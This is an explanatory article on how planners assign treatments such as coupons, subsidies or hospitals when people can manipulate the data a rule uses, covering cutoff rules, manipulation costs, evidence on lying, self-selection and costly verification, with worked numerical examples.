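# Assigning treatments when people can manipulate the data the rule uses: costly and costless manipulation

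## Assignment rules and the people who respond to them

Governments, schools, lenders and shops often use data such as reported income, test scores or purchase histories to decide who receives something valuable. Economists and statisticians call the valuable thing a *treatment*, the person or institution that hands it out the *planner*, and any characteristic the planner looks at a *covariate*. An *assignment rule* gives the probability of receiving the treatment for each value of the covariate. People who know the rule and want the treatment can change what the planner sees. For example, a family may give a false address near a good school, or a borrower may tidy up a credit file. The theory of assignment under manipulation studies what a planner can still achieve when people do this. It draws on economics, statistics, game theory and, more recently, computer science.

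*Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2020) gives about the simplest case, a shop with a coupon. The shop earns 10 dollars on a sale at full price and 5 dollars on a sale with the coupon. Half of its customers are *always-buyers*, who buy either way. The other half are *reluctant buyers*, who never buy at full price but buy with probability 0.75 if they have a coupon. The shop would like to send coupons only to reluctant buyers. It can't see which customers they are, but it can see each customer's shopping cart. As long as nothing depends on the cart, always-buyers check out immediately and reluctant buyers leave the product there, so the cart perfectly separates the two groups. The shop can therefore send a coupon to every customer whose cart has sat for more than a few minutes, but this only works until always-buyers find out, because they can also wait to get the coupon.

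Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms*, ran a randomised experiment with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, covering more than 100 million customers, in which some customers got discounts on products in their carts. Sales of the promoted products doubled on the day. In the following month, the same customers put a larger share of the products they looked at into their carts, possibly to get more discounts. UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment*, which describes an earlier version of the study, puts this increase at a tiny 0.41 percent and the fall in prices paid at 0.02 percent. But these customers were reacting to a promotion that had already ended, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would wait for a discount under a well-known standing rule. Alibaba was wary and did not expand the programme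 aggressively.

### The best rule when nobody reacts

Every customer has two *potential outcomes*: $Y(1)$, the shop's profit if the customer gets the coupon, and $Y(0)$, the profit if not. The *treatment effect* is the difference $Y(1)-Y(0)$. The shop never observes both outcomes for the same customer, so it must use averages. For an always-buyer, the effect is 5 − 10 = −5 dollars. For a reluctant buyer, it is 0.75 × 5 − 0 = 3.75 dollars on average.

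A sales forecast would reverse this ordering. Always-buyers are certain to use a coupon and reluctant buyers use one three times in four, so a shop that sent coupons to the people most likely to buy with one would pick the wrong half. Munro says this is why results about predicting behaviour don't carry over directly to assigning treatments.

The planner can tell people apart only by the covariate $x$. The relevant quantity is therefore the *conditional average treatment effect*, or CATE, the mean treatment effect among people who show a given covariate value:

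$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid X=x].$$

Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability of treatment at covariate value $x$, and $P(x)$ for the share of people who show that value. The mean outcome is then

$$E[Y] = \sum_x P(x)\,\big(\pi(x)\,E[Y(1)\mid x] + (1-\pi(x))\,E[Y(0)\mid x]\big)$$
$$= E[Y(0)] + \sum_x P(x)\,\pi(x)\,\tau(x).$$

The first term in the second line doesn't depend on the rule. In the sum, each $\pi(x)$ multiplies only its own $\tau(x)$, so the planner does best by setting $\pi(x)=1$ wherever the CATE is positive and $\pi(x)=0$ wherever it is negative. This is the standard positive-CATE rule, usually credited to Manski (2004), *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*. It is a *cutoff rule*, which treats everyone on one side of a line and no one on the other. A lottery can match it where the CATE is exactly zero, but can't beat it. To estimate the rule, a planner can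 run an ordinary randomised experiment and, for each covariate value, subtract the average outcome of the untreated from that of the treated.

This also depends on other assumptions besides fixed covariates, which Manski (2005) lists in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*: the planner cares about the sum of everybody's welfare, no budget limits the number of treatments, and nobody's outcome depends on what other people receive. With a tight budget, the planner may have to turn away people with a positive CATE because others gain more. Munro keeps these three assumptions and drops only the fixed covariates, so any failure of the cutoff rule in that model comes from people's reactions.

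If customers behave naturally, the coupon problem is easy. Customers who leave the product in the cart have a CATE of 3.75, customers who check out at once have a CATE of −5, and the shop sends coupons to the first group. Expected profits per customer, averaged over the whole population, compare like this:

| Who gets a coupon | From always-buyers | From reluctant buyers | Total per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
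| Nobody | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Everybody | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 3.75 = 1.875 | 4.375 |
| Reluctant buyers only | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 3.75 = 1.875 | 6.875 |

A shop that couldn't see the carts would give no coupons and earn 5 dollars per customer. It would give none because the average effect of a coupon over all customers is −0.625 dollars. Perfect targeting earns 6.875 dollars per customer, so the cart data are worth at most 1.875 dollars per customer, and manipulation can reduce that amount. Manski's book calls this difference the value of covariate information. With fixed covariates, it is never negative, and it is zero only when the same treatment is best for everyone.

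### When people move second

Once people can respond, the order of events matters. Munro uses four steps:

1. The planner announces the rule.
2. Each person, knowing the rule, chooses which covariate value to show.
3. A lottery with the announced probability decides who gets the treatment.
4. The outcomes follow, and the planner observes them.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the followers respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) brought the same structure to machine learning, with one party choosing a classifier and another choosing what to show it. Its aim was to design classifiers that stay close to optimal when everybody can inspect them. A planner might instead hope to avoid the problem by keeping the rule secret, as credit scorers often do for fear of gaming.

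In the second step a person weighs up

$$\text{probability of treatment at } x \;\times\; \text{value of the treatment to me} \;-\; \text{my cost of showing } x.$$

A person's *natural covariate* is the value they would show if nothing depended on it. Showing it costs nothing, but showing any other value has a *manipulation cost*, which can be money, time, effort or discomfort. Take an always-buyer who values the coupon at 5 dollars, because it takes 5 dollars off a purchase they would make anyway, and who would pay 3 dollars to avoid the wait. If waiting always brings a coupon, the customer waits and gains 2 dollars. If it brings one only half the time, waiting is worth 2.50 dollars on average, less than the 3 dollars they would pay to avoid it, so the customer checks out immediately. The formula assumes that people know the rule and value a lottery at its average payoff. Munro also allows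 for people who misread the rule, dislike lotteries or don't respond at all. In every version, people consider only the current round, not how their behaviour will affect next year's rule.

The algebra of the previous section no longer applies, because $P(x)$ and $\tau(x)$ now depend on the rule. Suppose waiting costs every always-buyer something, but less than 5 dollars, and the shop announces that every waiting cart will get a coupon. All the always-buyers now wait, everybody gets a coupon, and profit drops to 4.375. The CATE among waiting customers falls from 3.75 to the population average of −0.625. If the shop re-estimates the effect, it concludes that coupons for waiting carts lose money and withdraws them. The always-buyers go back to checking out immediately, the CATE returns to 3.75, and the shop's next estimate leads it to conclude that it should bring the coupons back. In this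 version of the problem, the shop can repeat this cycle forever, because every cutoff rule generates data that would lead it to choose a different one.

In other problems, repeated re-estimation does settle down. A *fixed-point rule* is the planner's best reply to the data that the rule itself produces, so re-estimating changes nothing. A *commitment rule* is the best rule when the planner moves first, foresees the response and cannot revise the rule afterwards; this is the Stackelberg solution. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) illustrates the difference with made-up numbers. A planner sets an allocation in proportion to an observed score, hoping to match each person's natural score. Before anyone games the score, a regression gives it a weight of 1. After rounds of gaming and re-estimation, the weight might settle at 0.7, where a fresh regression also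 returns 0.7. The commitment weight is lower, say 0.6. At that weight people manipulate less, so the score is more informative and a fresh regression would return about 0.75. A planner who stays at 0.6 knowingly leaves information unused and has to resist the temptation to use it.

Machine learning has its own names for the two ideas. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that follow its deployment, and "performatively optimal" if no other model, once deployed, would do better on the data that followed. They also give conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out that the optimal model can never do worse than a stable one, because the stable model is among the candidates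 from which the optimum is chosen. But the optimum is harder to find. A planner can verify a fixed point from the data in hand, but verifying a commitment rule requires knowing how people would have behaved under every other rule.

Some planners can't commit to the best rule even if they know what it is. Frankel and Kartik mention that a single bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose ground to its competitors. In a competitive market, the fixed point predicts what will happen, whereas a government agency or a dominant platform can choose between the fixed point and committing to the best rule.

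### What people can falsify, and at what price

How much manipulation matters depends on how difficult or expensive it is to show a false covariate. An applicant can easily write on an unchecked form that a subsidy would be very useful, whether or not it's true. Economists call such costless reports *soft information*. At the other extreme are facts that nobody can falsify, such as a date of birth in a reliable register. In classical models of evidence, a person either has a document and can show it freely, or doesn't have it and cannot produce it at all.

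Much of the data that planners use can be falsified, but only if someone goes to some trouble or does something unpleasant. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) call such data "semi-hard" in *Score-based mechanisms*. Their examples include families who submit fake addresses to get into popular schools and doctors who escalate a patient's treatment to move the patient up a transplant list.

Some people can also manipulate their data more easily than others. In an example from *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026), an agency offers a subsidised credit-building programme and looks at applicants' credit files. An applicant can improve the file by becoming an authorised user on somebody else's well-established credit card. This may take a fee and some time, and it requires a friend or relative who has a good account and is willing to share it. An applicant who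 knows such a person has more *gaming ability*, which in this literature means a lower cost of moving the covariate. Unequal costs are worse for the planner than high ones, because the observed file then reflects both the applicant's natural record and how easily the applicant could improve it.

### Manipulation, improvement and what people want

Becoming an authorised user changes an applicant's credit file but may not change their finances. If their finances stay the same, they will benefit from the programme as much or as little as before. *Manipulation* here means changing the covariate without changing the treatment effect. Bong assumes that the effect stays the same. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, since an always-buyer who waits for a coupon, for example, breaks no rule.

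Other responses are real changes. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, object that classical models treat every response as cosmetic, even though coursework may make a student better prepared for college and financial discipline may make a borrower more likely to repay. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, explain this distinction causally. An employer might screen programmers by their contributions to open-source software, leading applicants to contribute more. The applicants improve if contributing makes people better programmers. But if good programmers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions change the hiring decision without changing skill. Data on past applicants can look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that any general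 method for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a hard problem of causal inference. The assumption of pure manipulation therefore needs to be justified for each application. It looks safe for a few minutes' wait at an online checkout, but much less safe for test preparation, where students may spend some of the hours learning the subject.

Whether a person wants the treatment is also separate from the treatment effect. Always-buyers want the coupon because it saves them 5 dollars, which is the amount the shop loses. In Bong's model, too, a person with a negative CATE may still want the treatment. Wanting the treatment can also coincide with a positive effect. In Munro's second example, a firm offers a product upgrade to customers who complete a certification course. Advanced users want the upgrade and become more profitable once they have it, while basic users have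 no use for it and skip the course. The extra people the rule draws into the course are therefore the ones the firm wants to reach.

Bong gives an identity for how manipulation affects the planner's goal under a yes-or-no rule. Compared with a world in which everyone shows their natural covariate, the gain or loss is exactly the sum of the treatment effects of the people who manipulated their way in. Manipulation therefore hurts the planner's goal when most of these people have negative effects and helps it when most have positive ones.

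### Three ways to lose

Even so, a rule can fall short of perfect targeting in more ways than by letting the wrong people in. Let $\tau$ be the CATE at a person's natural covariate. Bong splits the shortfall in treatment gains into two terms:

$$\text{shortfall} = E[\max(\tau,0)\cdot 1\{\text{untreated}\}] + E[\max(-\tau,0)\cdot 1\{\text{treated}\}].$$

The first term is the benefit missed by people whom the treatment would have helped but who didn't get it. The second is the harm done by treating people who should have gone without. In the coupon problem, each reluctant buyer without a coupon costs the shop 3.75 dollars, and each always-buyer with one costs it 5. A treatment that does no good but costs something to provide belongs in the second term, because its effect net of that cost is negative. A stricter rule reduces the second term by keeping out more manipulators, but it increases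 the first by also keeping out people who would benefit but can't afford to meet it.

The formula leaves out the cost of manipulation to the people who do it. Neither Bong nor Frankel and Kartik subtract this cost from the planner's objective, while Perez-Richet and Skreta let the planner count it. Counting it can change the planner's judgment of a rule. Suppose the always-buyer from earlier puts up with a 3-dollar nuisance to get a 5-dollar coupon, for a net gain of 2 dollars. A shop that looks only at its profit counts a loss of 5 dollars. A planner who cares equally about shops and customers counts a loss of 3 dollars, for the waiting, because the other 5 dollars simply move from the shop to the customer.

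## Free reports when everyone wants the treatment

Asking people on a form is the simplest way to find out who would benefit from a treatment, but it doesn't work if the answers are soft information and everyone wants the treatment. Everyone then gives whichever answer is most likely to get them treated, so the planner learns nothing from the question.

This argument has four premises:

1. Reports are free. No report costs a person anything, whether it's true or false.
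2. Everyone prefers a higher probability of treatment to a lower one.
3. The planner has nothing to go on except the report.
4. The planner can't charge fees, check answers or hold a report against someone later.

If all four hold, every assignment rule collapses into a lottery in which everyone has the same chance.

### Why every rule collapses

Let $\pi(r)$ be the probability of treatment after report $r$, and let $\bar\pi$ be the highest probability that the rule attaches to any report. A person who values the treatment at $v>0$ gets $v\,\pi(r)$ from sending report $r$, with no cost to subtract. They can't do better than to send a report that brings probability $\bar\pi$. This holds for any positive $v$, any natural covariate and any treatment effect, so everyone ends up with the same probability $\bar\pi$. The mean outcome is then

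$$E[Y] = E[Y(0)] + \bar\pi\,E[Y(1)-Y(0)].$$

This is linear in $\bar\pi$, so the planner should treat everyone if the average effect is positive and no one if it is negative. If the average effect is positive but only a fifth of applicants can be treated, the best available rule is a lottery that gives each applicant a one-in-five chance.

Suppose a form has three possible answers, and the agency gives the subsidy to 90 percent of people who pick the first, 50 percent of those who pick the second and 10 percent of those who pick the third. Everyone picks the first, so the agency pays the subsidy to a random 90 percent of applicants. If several reports tie for the highest probability of treatment, people might choose among them truthfully, but this doesn't help the planner, because all those reports lead to the same chance of treatment. A longer form doesn't help either, since a set of ten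 answers is a single report with more possible values.

Bong's model gives the same result when manipulation costs are zero. Bong defines a person's *access burden* as the least it would cost them to show a covariate that the rule treats. People get the treatment if it is worth at least this much to them. When reports are free, the burden is zero for everybody if the rule treats any report, so the planner can only treat everyone or no one. By Bong's formula for the shortfall, treating no one loses all the benefits, $E[\max(\tau,0)]$, and treating everyone does all the harm, $E[\max(-\tau,0)]$. The planner picks the smaller loss. If the treatment helps everybody, that loss is zero and the planner doesn't need the reports. This loss is largest when the possible benefits and harms are both large and roughly equal.

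### The coupon shop when waiting is free

In the coupon example, suppose that always-buyers don't mind leaving a product in the cart for a few minutes. If the shop gives waiting customers a coupon with probability $p$, all the always-buyers wait, and profit per customer is

$$0.5\,(10-5p) + 0.5\,(3.75p) = 5 - 0.625p.$$

The best choice is $p=0$. The shop gives no coupons and earns 5 dollars per customer, so it loses the whole 1.875 dollars that the cart data were worth.

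In Munro's version of the example, reluctant buyers always leave the product in the cart, whatever the rule. The shop can't use this by giving coupons to people who check out immediately, because those would all be always-buyers. The collapse only requires that the people the shop wants to avoid can change their behavior freely.

### Which premises hold in practice

Many real programmes violate at least one of the last three premises. Some agencies check answers, and some offer treatments that not everyone wants; either can make free reports useful. Munro rules out payments and outside messages to keep the results comparable with Manski's. Charging a fee would not necessarily solve the problem, because the people willing to pay may not be the ones who benefit. An always-buyer, for example, would pay up to 5 dollars for a coupon.

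The first premise looks safe, since ticking a box takes no effort. But it also requires that people don't mind lying, and many do.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled data from 90 experimental studies of lying. The studies use a design that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013. A participant rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the result and typically earns more for a higher report. Nobody can prove that any one report is false, so a participant who cared only about money would always report the highest-paying result. The researchers know how often each result should come up, so they can estimate how much a group gained by lying.

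Abeler and colleagues put all the reports on a common scale. A group scores 0 if it earns what honest reporting would bring on average, and 1 if everyone reports the best result. Across 44,390 participants in 47 countries, the average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They also found that in experiments with repeated coin tosses, fewer than 1 in 20 participants claimed the winning side every time.

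The useful number for a planner is the share of people who tell the truth when lying would benefit them. In a coin-toss experiment with a score of 0.234, about 62 percent of participants would report the winning side. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, about 23 percent of those who saw the losing side lied, and the other 77 percent told the truth against their own interest.

### How much honesty the shop needs

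Leaving a product in a cart isn't a statement, so an always-buyer who waits may not feel dishonest at all. Suppose instead that the shop asks each customer, "Would you buy this at full price?" and gives a coupon to everyone who answers no. Let $h$ be the share of always-buyers who truthfully answer yes. Profit per customer is now

$$\underbrace{0.5h \times 10}_{\text{honest always-buyers}} + \underbrace{0.5(1-h)\times 5}_{\text{other always-buyers}} + \underbrace{1.875}_{\text{reluctant buyers}} = 4.375 + 2.5h.$$

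This is more than the 5 dollars from giving no coupons only if $h$ is above one quarter. If half the always-buyers are honest, the shop earns 5.625 dollars, which gives it a third of the 1.875 dollars that perfect targeting would add. If 77 percent are honest, it earns about 6.29 dollars and gets more than two-thirds of that gain. So the collapse result is a poor prediction for this shop if its customers behave like the laboratory participants.

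People who want a treatment may misreport their circumstances to get it. *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) studied a Mexican anti-poverty programme in which families first reported their circumstances and then received a household visit, so comparing the two shows who hid what. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the questionnaire covered things like family size per room, the schooling of the head of the household, and whether the family had a vehicle or a refrigerator. The economist Chris Blattman, in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I'd thought of*, reports the study's finding that 83 percent of recipients who owned a car said they didn't, and that 73 percent of those with a phone and 53 percent of those with a washing machine also denied having one.

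If only 17 percent of always-buyers were honest, as among the car owners, the shop would earn 4.80 dollars per customer, less than it would earn by giving no coupons. But Blattman's figures are for people who received the programme, and hiding a car presumably helped them get in, so the figures may overstate lying among all applicants. On the other hand, these families lied even though the procedure included a household visit.

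Some of the same families also lied in ways that made them look less poor. Among recipients without a toilet, 39 percent said they had one. Martinelli and Parker attribute such answers to embarrassment. They found that larger benefits made families more likely to hide what they owned and less likely to claim things they didn't have. J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, says that a question about possessions in Indonesia may have changed what households reported without changing what they bought.

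### Honesty as a manipulation cost

An always-buyer who gives up a 5-dollar coupon to avoid telling a lie behaves like someone for whom the lie costs more than 5 dollars. If everyone valued the coupon equally and disliked lying equally, either all the always-buyers would lie or none would. A stable mix of honest people and liars therefore means that the cost of lying, or the value of the treatment, differs between people. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, discomfort from lying and gaming ability are both personal traits that affect the cost of falsifying a score, and the planner can't observe either.

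Scruples can be hard to tell apart from other reasons not to manipulate data, as Munro's example shows. The model involves no lying, but always-buyers differ in how much they dislike waiting. Their cost of waiting is spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars, so when every waiting cart gets a 5-dollar coupon, half the always-buyers wait and half check out immediately. The shop earns 5.625 dollars, and the average effect of a coupon among those who get one is 0.83 dollars, both the same as when half its customers are honest. The two cases differ only when the reward changes. If customers came to value the coupon more, more of Munro's always-buyers would wait, but people who wouldn't lie for any reward would still tell the truth.

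Experiments suggest that few people are unconditionally honest. Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 participants to find out why people tell the truth. In one, participants drew from an urn and earned more if they reported the better of two results. When the researchers raised the true share of good draws from 10 to 60 percent, the share of participants who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A person who claims a good draw looks less suspicious when good draws are common. A dislike of lying alone can't explain the increase, because a false report is equally false in both cases. In another experiment, participants lied less when the researchers could see the true result. The explanation that best fits all the results is that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

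An agency should expect less honesty when it asks about a common condition than about a rare one. If 60 percent of applicants really are in need, a false claim of need is unlikely to stand out.

### Higher stakes

Laboratory evidence doesn't clearly support the standard economic prediction that people lie more when they have more to gain. Abeler and colleagues pooled studies in which the most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and found that the amount made almost no difference to how much people lied. They concluded that raising the stakes further was unlikely to make everyone lie.

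Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, even found less lying at the highest stakes. They had 560 participants in France report a number from one to six in each of 20 rounds, and the software recorded the true number, so the researchers could identify each lie. Participants lied much less when the payoffs ran from 4 to 24 euros than when they ran from 1 to 6 euros or from 10 to 60 cents, but lying increased over the 20 rounds at every level of pay. By contrast, Abeler and colleagues had found that repetition was associated with slightly lower reports. The difference matters for a standing rule because people may face it many times.

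Le Maux and colleagues explain how higher stakes can work in either direction. In their model, a person lies if the extra money is worth more than the total cost of lying, which has three parts:

- a fixed moral cost, which differs between people
- a reputational cost, which rises with the payoff claimed
- a social cost, which falls as the person comes to believe that more of the others are lying

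If the harm to a liar's reputation rises faster than the gain from lying, higher stakes make people more honest. If it rises more slowly, or if nobody could find out about the lie, only a fixed moral aversion to lying holds people back, and a large enough gain outweighs it. This account fits a 2017 experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy, cited by Le Maux and colleagues, in which participants with no fear of exposure lied more when the payoff was higher.

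Concern for others may also weaken as stakes rise. Gneezy and Kajackaite (2020), in *Externalities, stakes, and lying*, paired each potential liar with a second person who would lose money from a lie. People lied less than when they played alone, but the difference disappeared when the stakes were five times larger. This matters when places are limited, because a false claim may then take a place from someone else.

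The laboratory prizes were all worth far less than a place at a good school or a subsidy paid for years, so the flat relationship up to 50 dollars is good evidence about coupons but weak evidence about large public benefits. The Mexican study, in which larger benefits led to more hiding, is a better guide to those.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies how much information reports convey as the cost of lying falls. An informed sender reports a number to a receiver, who then makes a decision. The sender always wants the receiver to believe that the number is higher than it is, and bigger lies cost more. When lying is very costly, reports are close to the truth. At lower costs almost everyone exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and corrects for it, so the receiver can still infer the low numbers. Reports have an upper limit, so senders with high numbers end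 up making the same top claims. As the cost approaches zero, more senders make these claims, and at zero, if interests conflict strongly enough, the reports contain no information. In this model, multiplying what the sender stands to gain by ten has the same effect as dividing the cost of lying by ten.

The receiver in Kartik's model responds to reports instead of committing to a rule, so the model doesn't carry over exactly to a planner. But it suggests that honesty will help least when the planner wants to pick out the neediest few, because exaggeration is concentrated among the claims of greatest need. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested several theories of communication in an experiment where senders could use free messages, spend money to make their messages more credible, or do both. Senders preferred free messages, but these tended to break down as the two sides' interests diverged.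 Kartik's model fitted the behaviour best.

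## How free reports can still inform a decision

Honesty is only one reason a planner can learn from free reports. The collapse argument also assumes that everyone wants the treatment, that the planner can't check answers, and that the planner has nothing else to give or take away. If any of these assumptions is false, the planner may be able to design a rule that gives different people a reason to send different reports.

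The wording of the question matters if the planner is also relying on people's honesty. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) compares procedures in which people make statements about themselves with equivalent ones whose options have neutral labels. Picking "option B" isn't a lie, so a dislike of lying can't keep anyone from manipulating the neutral version.

### Letting people choose

Suppose that some people want the treatment and others don't. The assignment rule then works like a menu, from which people pick the report they like best. If reports are free and the treatment is yes-or-no, each item on the menu is just a probability of treatment. People who want the treatment pick the highest probability on offer, $\bar\pi$, and everyone else picks the lowest, $\underline\pi$. Let $w$ be the share of people who want the treatment, $\tau_1$ their mean treatment effect, and $\tau_0$ the mean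 effect among the others. The mean outcome is

$$E[Y] = E[Y(0)] + w\,\bar\pi\,\tau_1 + (1-w)\,\underline\pi\,\tau_0.$$

If $\tau_1 \ge 0$ and $\tau_0 \le 0$, the planner should let everyone choose by setting $\bar\pi=1$ and $\underline\pi=0$. Munro's product upgrade meets this condition, because the customers who want it are the ones it makes more profitable. The planner should treat everyone if both effects are positive and no one if both are negative.

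In the remaining case, the people who want the treatment have a negative mean effect and the others have a positive one. The planner would like to give the lower probability of treatment to those who want it, but they would then switch to the other report. The planner's best option is to make the two probabilities equal, so the rule again does not depend on the report.

An ordinary experiment can't show which case applies, because it doesn't reveal who would have chosen the treatment. Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing Who Chooses*, solve this by adding a third group. They assign some people to the treatment, keep others out, and let the rest decide. They call people who would opt in *takers*. The choice group differs from the untreated group only in that its takers got the treatment, so

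$$\text{mean effect for takers} = \frac{\text{mean outcome in choice group} - \text{mean outcome in untreated group}}{\text{share who opt in}}.$$

Comparing the treated group with the choice group gives the mean effect for non-takers in the same way. Both calculations assume that the treatment has the same effect whether people choose it or are assigned it.

The researchers ran this experiment with Japan's Ministry of the Environment in the summer of 2020. The treatment was a rebate of 100 yen for each kilowatt-hour a household cut from its electricity use between 1 and 5 pm during one week in August, compared with its July average. Of 3,870 households, 1,486 got the rebate offer, 1,577 didn't, and 807 could opt in by email or prepaid postcard. No household could lose money from the rebate, yet only 37 percent of those 807 opted in. So the premise that everyone wants the treatment may fail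 even when a programme offers free money, if signing up takes a little effort.

The planner's goal was to save expensive peak electricity, net of an administrative cost of about 291 yen per participating household. A household that enrolled and saved almost nothing therefore had a negative effect. Compared with no programme, the estimated gains were:

| Policy | Gain per household (yen) |
|---|---|
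| Rebate for everyone | 120.7 |
| Everyone chooses | 180.6 |
| Household data determine who gets the rebate | 186.4 |
| Household data determine who gets it, who doesn't and who chooses | 477.0 |

The first two gains were too imprecise to rule out zero. Taken at face value, they imply a mean effect of about 486 yen for takers and −95 yen for non-takers, so free choice narrowly passes the test for the population as a whole. But the effects differed widely between groups. The best policy let 45 percent of households choose, and among them the mean effect was 2,203 yen for takers and −742 yen for non-takers. It gave the rebate to another 31 percent without asking them. In that group, the mean effect was 600 yen for those who would not have taken the rebate if given the choice, a gain that free choice would have lost. The policy kept out the remaining 24 percent, for whom the estimated effect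 on takers was −738 yen, though with a wide margin of error.

A standing programme might not achieve the full 477 yen. The policy sorted households partly by their survey answers about income, how many people were usually at home, and how good they thought they were at saving energy. They gave those answers before the experiment, when nothing depended on them. If households knew that some answers would shut them out of the rebate, those who wanted it could change their answers. The researchers did guard against another kind of manipulation by waiting until July was over to explain how they would calculate the July baseline.

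Elsewhere, people who benefit less are more likely to opt in. *Mind the Gap* (2023) studies reminders that help households renew their welfare benefits on time. Households with more resources, which qualified for smaller benefits and gained less from the reminders, were somewhat more likely to sign up. The correlation was weak, but a planner who relies on self-selection needs the opposite one. Sending reminders to everyone who doesn't opt out would avoid the problem.

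A high take-up rate doesn't show that self-selection works either. *Rebate versus Matching, Again* (2026) compares two equally generous subsidies for charitable giving: a rebate, which returns part of the gift to the donor, and matching, which adds to the gift. Among participants who understood the schemes well, the two raised similar amounts for the charity when compulsory and attracted similar shares of participants when optional (64 percent for the rebate and 65 percent for matching). But optional matching raised much more for the charity, because the rebate lost much of its effect when people could choose.

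### Checking claims at a cost

When everyone wants the treatment, a planner can still learn from reports by checking some of them. Because checks cost money, the planner has to choose which reports to check. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) work out how to choose when the planner has one item to give away, can't charge for it, and can pay to learn the truth about any applicant.

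Suppose two towns want a hospital and the government can build only one. Each town knows how valuable the hospital would be there, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the government knows only that all values are equally likely. A study that reveals a town's true value costs 0.08. Without studies, both towns would claim a value of 1, and the government would have to guess, getting an average value of 0.5.

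The best procedure starts by making one of the towns, say A, the *favoured agent*. It then works like this:

1. Both towns report their values.
2. If B reports less than 0.40, A gets the hospital and the government studies neither town.
3. If B reports more than 0.40, the government studies whichever town made the higher report. That town gets the hospital if its report was true, and the other town gets it if not.

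Neither town can gain by lying. If B's value is low, an exaggerated report either loses to A's or leads to a study that reveals the exaggeration. A's report makes no difference when B's report is below 0.40, because A gets the hospital anyway. When B's is higher, A can win with a top report only if a study confirms it.

With these numbers, the average value of the hospital minus the cost of studies is:

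| Procedure | Average net value |
|---|---|
| Pick a town without studying either | 0.500 |
| Always study the town with the higher report | 0.587 |
| Favour town A, with a threshold of 0.40 | 0.608 |
| Know both values for free | 0.667 |

The threshold comes from comparing the two things the government can do once it has seen B's report. It can give the hospital to A unseen, which is worth A's expected value, or pay for a study and choose the better town. If $t$ is A's unknown value, $c$ the cost of a study and $t^*$ the report from B at which the two options are equally good, then

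$$E[t] = E[\max(t,t^*)] - c.$$

When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this becomes $t^{*2}/2 = c$, so a cost of 0.08 gives a threshold of 0.40. If the towns cost different amounts to study, the government compares each town's reported value minus the cost of studying it.

Why can't a cleverer procedure do better? Let $p_i(t)$ be the chance that town $i$ gets the hospital when it reports $t$, and $q_i(t)$ the chance that it gets it after a study. A town that falsely reports $t$ succeeds only if there is no study, so its chance is $p_i(t)-q_i(t)$, whatever its true value. Now let $\varphi_i$ be the lowest chance that any honest report gives the town. If no lie succeeds with a probability above $\varphi_i$, no version of the town wants to lie. The government wants to do as few studies as possible, so it sets $q_i(t)=p_i(t)-\varphi_i$, and its average payoff becomes

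$$E\Big[\sum_i \big(p_i(t_i)\,(t_i-c_i) + \varphi_i c_i\big)\Big].$$

The guarantee $\varphi_i$ saves money on studies, but it forces the government to sometimes give the hospital to a town where it would do little good. For a given threshold, the payoff is a linear function of the guarantees, so spreading them across towns can't do better than concentrating them on the best single town, the favoured agent. In the example, A's guarantee is 0.4, the chance that B's value is below the threshold, and B has no guarantee. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal procedure amounts to a favoured-agent procedure or a lottery over several of them.

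The favoured town is the one the government least wants to study, so a town is more likely to be favoured if it costs more to study. This gives every town a reason to make itself harder to study. Being favoured doesn't guarantee a high chance of winning. In one of the paper's examples, the favoured applicant wins only slightly more than 1 percent of the time, because the other applicant nearly always clears the threshold.

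The planner may also prefer to keep the good, as when a treatment would do more harm than good. In effect, the planner can then act as the favoured agent: nobody gets the good without a successful check. The coupon shop is an even simpler case because it has enough coupons for everyone. Suppose it can look up a customer's past purchases for $k$ dollars and tell whether the customer is a reluctant buyer. If it looks up everyone who asks for a coupon, always-buyers gain nothing by asking, and profit per customer is

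$$5 + 0.5\,(3.75-k).$$

Checking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 3.75 dollars. The shop must check every claim, because an always-buyer loses nothing by asking if the only penalty is refusal. If the shop could fine false claimants 5 dollars, the value of the coupon, it would need to check only half the claims.

Sometimes a planner learns the truth only after the decision, as when an employer hires an applicant and then finds out how good they are. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2014), in *Mechanism Design with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Punishments*, study this case when the employer can impose only a limited penalty, such as dismissal. Suppose that a liar who is hired and then dismissed still keeps 40 percent of the job's value. Weak applicants will then tell the truth only if their chance of being hired with an honest report is at least 40 percent of their chance with the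 best report.

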